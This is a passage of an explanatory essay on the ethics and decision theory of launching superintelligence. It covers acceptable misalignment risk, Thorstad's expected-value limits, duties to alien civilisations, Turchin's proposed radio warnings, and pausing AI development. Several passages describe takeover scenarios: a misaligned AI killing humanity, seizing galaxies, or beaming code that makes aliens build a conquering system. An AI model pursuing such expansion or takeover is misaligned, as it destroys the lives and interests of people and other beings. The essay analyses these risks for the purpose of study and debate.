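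He also points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. People who care only about their own lifespans could therefore accept an even higher chance of misalignment, perhaps 100%. An AI that cured ageing on Earth and then seized every galaxy within reach might be good for everyone alive today but still destroy nearly all the value in the accessible universe.

Safety research can raise the chance of disaster when the people deciding whether to launch have different aims. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, but that selfish people should accept more. Suppose a developer has the preferences in Bostrom's simplest model and would launch at any risk below 97%. The developer waits while the risk is 99%, but launches if a new safety technique lowers it to 90%. The technique has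 then raised the chance of disaster from zero to 90%.

### Objections to relying on astronomical value

Many people distrust what philosophers call fanatical arguments, in which a tiny probability of an enormous benefit outweighs everything else. If the future could hold 10³² lives, reducing existential risk by one in a trillion would be worth more in expectation than saving everyone alive today for certain.

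Defenders can reply that the probabilities are tiny only for individuals. A voter has little chance of deciding an election, but that doesn't make the choice of government unimportant. If Shulman and Thornley are right that one country could reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points in a decade, its chance of preventing one is one in a thousand. The chance of the full payoff may still be tiny, because most of the 10³² lives depend on humanity settling distant galaxies, which may itself be very unlikely. People who refuse to act on such possibilities can still support the measures that pass a cost-benefit test.

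Christian Tarsney considers a related worry in "The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism", that a later event may cancel the difference we make by preventing a catastrophe. Another disaster might destroy the civilisation we saved, or another civilisation might have filled the empty space if we had died out. He models such events as equally likely each year, and compares a civilisation that stays the same size with one whose volume grows with the cube of time as it spreads through space.

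If q is the yearly chance of a cancelling event, the expected value of preventing the catastrophe is proportional to 1/q for a civilisation that stays on Earth and 1/q⁴ for one that spreads through space. Small differences in q therefore matter much more in the second case. Suppose we are 99.9% sure that q is one in a thousand and give a 0.1% chance to one in a million. The two possibilities contribute about equally to expected value if the civilisation stays on Earth, but the unlikely one contributes about a billion times as much if it spreads through space.

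Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the far future looks robust if we simply maximise expected value. But on some reasonable views about the world, the case depends on tiny probabilities of enormous value. This brings back the first objection, because someone who ignores the 0.1% chance will find the far future much less important.

Thorstad raises a different problem in *High risk, low reward*. People often argue that preventing existential catastrophe matters so much partly because the danger is so high. But if the danger stays high, humanity won't last long anyway. Suppose each century is worth v and has the same risk of extinction, R. The expected value of the future is

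v × (1 − R) / R

If the risk of catastrophe is 20% in every century, the expected value of the future is only four times the value of one century. Removing all the risk from this century alone gains exactly the value of one century, however high the risk is, because later centuries remain just as dangerous. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth the same as halving it from 2% to 1%. An action that lowers this century's risk by a trillionth of its current level is worth a trillionth of the value of one century, and lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

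The future is more valuable if civilisation grows, but pessimism about existential risk still lowers its estimated value. This table gives Thorstad's results for an action that removes a tenth of this century's risk.

| Risk per century | Value grows in proportion to time | Value grows with the square of time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5v | 4.5v |
| 2% | 5v | 495v |
| 0.2% | 50v | 49,950v |
| 0.02% | 500v | 5 million v |

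Cutting risk by a tenth in every century, including this one, doesn't add much value either. If R is 20% and value doesn't grow, the reduction is worth five-ninths of v.

The best reply is that we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils. Technology has made us able to destroy ourselves, but we may learn to control it if we survive the next few centuries. Suppose the risk stays at 20% per century for five centuries and then falls to 0.01%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 82v, compared with 0.1v if the danger never falls. If the perilous period lasts 50 centuries, the value drops back to about 0.1v, because we would almost certainly die before it ended. Thorstad doesn't think there is good evidence that the risk will soon fall so far. People who expect aligned superintelligence to end most other dangers have a reason to disagree, but they first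 have to explain why building it won't itself cause a catastrophe.

Thorstad's limit applies to value that depends on our survival, but an expanding AI could also destroy value that doesn't. Suppose each century brings a 10% chance that a pandemic kills everyone and a 10% chance that a misaligned AI kills everyone and then expands. Humanity will die out soon either way, but good neighbours could settle our region only if a pandemic ended our history. Removing this century's AI risk has a 10% chance of preventing an AI disaster, and if it does, there is a 50% chance that a pandemic later kills us before an AI can. The neighbours' expected gain is therefore 5% of the value they could have created in our region, which could be vastly more than v but is zero if there are no neighbours.

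### Precaution towards other civilisations

Those neighbours would have no say in whether we took the risk. If an AI from Earth destroyed an inhabited world, it would wrong its victims on almost any moral view, including one that cares only about people who exist. Suppose a launch has a 1% chance of killing 20 billion people on another planet. The expected death toll there is 200 million, even if everyone on Earth accepts the gamble. Counting outsiders has some precedent. Shulman and Thornley note that the Biden administration included harm to people abroad when it estimated the cost of carbon emissions.

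Taking empty space is harder to judge. If aliens would have settled a galaxy in a billion years, an AI that gets there first prevents their descendants from existing but may harm no one who is alive. On the total view, preventing those lives can be as bad as killing the descendants. On a strict person-affecting view, it isn't a loss unless the aliens alive today live long enough to need the space or care what becomes of it.

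Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests we may also owe other civilisations something like good citizenship. He uses "cosmic host" for whatever beings have the most influence across all of existence, such as advanced civilisations, superintelligences, the makers of a simulation we live in, or a god. He thinks such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite. Its members might have agreed on norms, as countries have agreed on the Geneva Conventions, and they might do this without meeting, by predicting one another's choices.

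Bostrom gives moral and prudential reasons to respect these norms. If everyone else in a train compartment wants the window open, you may have a reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. The host may also understand morality better than we do, or be able to affect what happens to us later. Bostrom therefore wants any superintelligence we build to cooperate with others and keep to its fair share of resources. We shouldn't decide for ourselves what share is fair, since the host might give votes to each civilisation, to each person, or to those who arrived first.

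Being a good citizen in Bostrom's sense differs from maximising total value. If our neighbours would use their galaxies a tenth as well as we would, taking those galaxies would increase total value, as long as war didn't destroy too much. A good citizen would leave the galaxies alone if the cosmic host's norms required it, but we don't know what those norms are. Bostrom also allows that misaligned AIs from different civilisations might all end up with similar goals. If such AIs made up most of the host, we might have reason to fear its norms, but it is much less clear that we would have a moral duty to follow them.

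Alexey Turchin has defended a more immediate precaution, which is to use existing radio transmitters to warn aliens that Earth may soon produce a dangerous AI and that they should never run code or build machines from later messages sent from Earth. A misaligned AI could send such messages at the speed of light, and a civilisation that followed the instructions would build the system that conquers it. A warning sent by radio travels at the same speed, so it would arrive before any message the AI sent later.

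The warning might also help us. An AI that expects resistance elsewhere has less to gain from seizing Earth. The message could ask aliens to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well, which would give the AI a reason to spare us. Turchin suggests aiming at the Andromeda galaxy, partly because nearby aliens probably know about us already. An AI would have to wait about five million years for a reply before concluding that nobody there was listening.

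Critics answer that we don't know where any listeners are, that reaching them would take an enormous amount of energy, and that the money could save lives on Earth. They also doubt that the broadcast would change an AI's calculations, since the AI would already be unsure whether aliens were watching. A public campaign to warn aliens could make other work on AI safety look ridiculous. And if we later built a safe AI, anyone who believed the warning would have reason to distrust that AI.

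Broadcasting a warning might also attract an attack. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, describes a "dark forest" in which every civilisation hides because it can't be sure of the others' intentions. In a simple game, Earth can broadcast or stay silent, and aliens who hear a broadcast can reply, ignore it or attack. Silence is the better choice because Earth gains nothing from a reply and may lose everything in an attack. But the game's payoffs don't include protecting the listeners or deterring an AI, which are the purposes of the warning. Turchin's side adds that our atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, so anyone able to attack us probably knows where we are.

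Naudé draws the opposite lesson about AI development. He argues that any advanced civilisation we meet is likely to be an AI, and that we can't align an AI somebody else has built. He therefore recommends accelerating our own AI as a precaution. But the distances are so large that an earlier start would gain little. In the earlier example, where we meet our neighbours 250 million light years away, starting ten years sooner would enlarge our region by about six parts in 100 million, and even a very small increase in the risk of misalignment would outweigh that gain.

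### Waiting without giving up

Naudé's worry is a stronger objection to never building superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, Soares supports delaying it until we know how to align it, but thinks giving it up for ever would be a terrible mistake, partly because he expects aliens or their AI to overpower humans who lack it. Even if neither came, he thinks we would probably achieve far less without superintelligence, though people might still do well if dissatisfied groups could always leave and start again elsewhere.

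He separates two problems that a delay could help to solve. The easier one is to build an AI that can safely do a single job, such as stopping others from building dangerous AIs. The harder one is to align an AI well enough to trust it with open-ended tasks. If we solved the first, we could take as long as we needed to solve the second.

His odds give a rough idea of how much value we would lose by never building superintelligence. A future without it has an expected value of about 0.05 on the first set of values used earlier for his outcomes, in which Weak Utopia is worth a tenth of Strong Utopia. An aligned superintelligence is worth 1 and a misaligned one about 0, so if we had to choose between launching now and never launching, we should launch if the chance of success were above 5%. On the more generous second set of values, the future without superintelligence is worth about 0.26, so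 we would need a 26% chance of success.

The first threshold is close to the one in Bostrom's simplest model, which accepts a risk of up to 97%, although the two calculations measure different things. Both compare launching now with never launching, and waiting can be much better than either. Soares's numbers also leave out the loss of any space that aliens would have kept if the AI hadn't taken it. If that loss were worth 0.1, the first threshold would rise from about 5% to 13%.

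A temporary pause could still become permanent by accident. Bostrom compares this to someone who has decided to swim but keeps putting off getting into the cold water. Even without procrastination, if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each group may reasonably prefer to wait a few more decades and then hand the decision to successors who feel the same way. He thinks a worldwide ban is more likely to become permanent than a pause in which the leading developer uses its head start for extra safety work, because the developer's pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any such lead is now only a few months, far less than the decades of delay that the total-value calculation can require.
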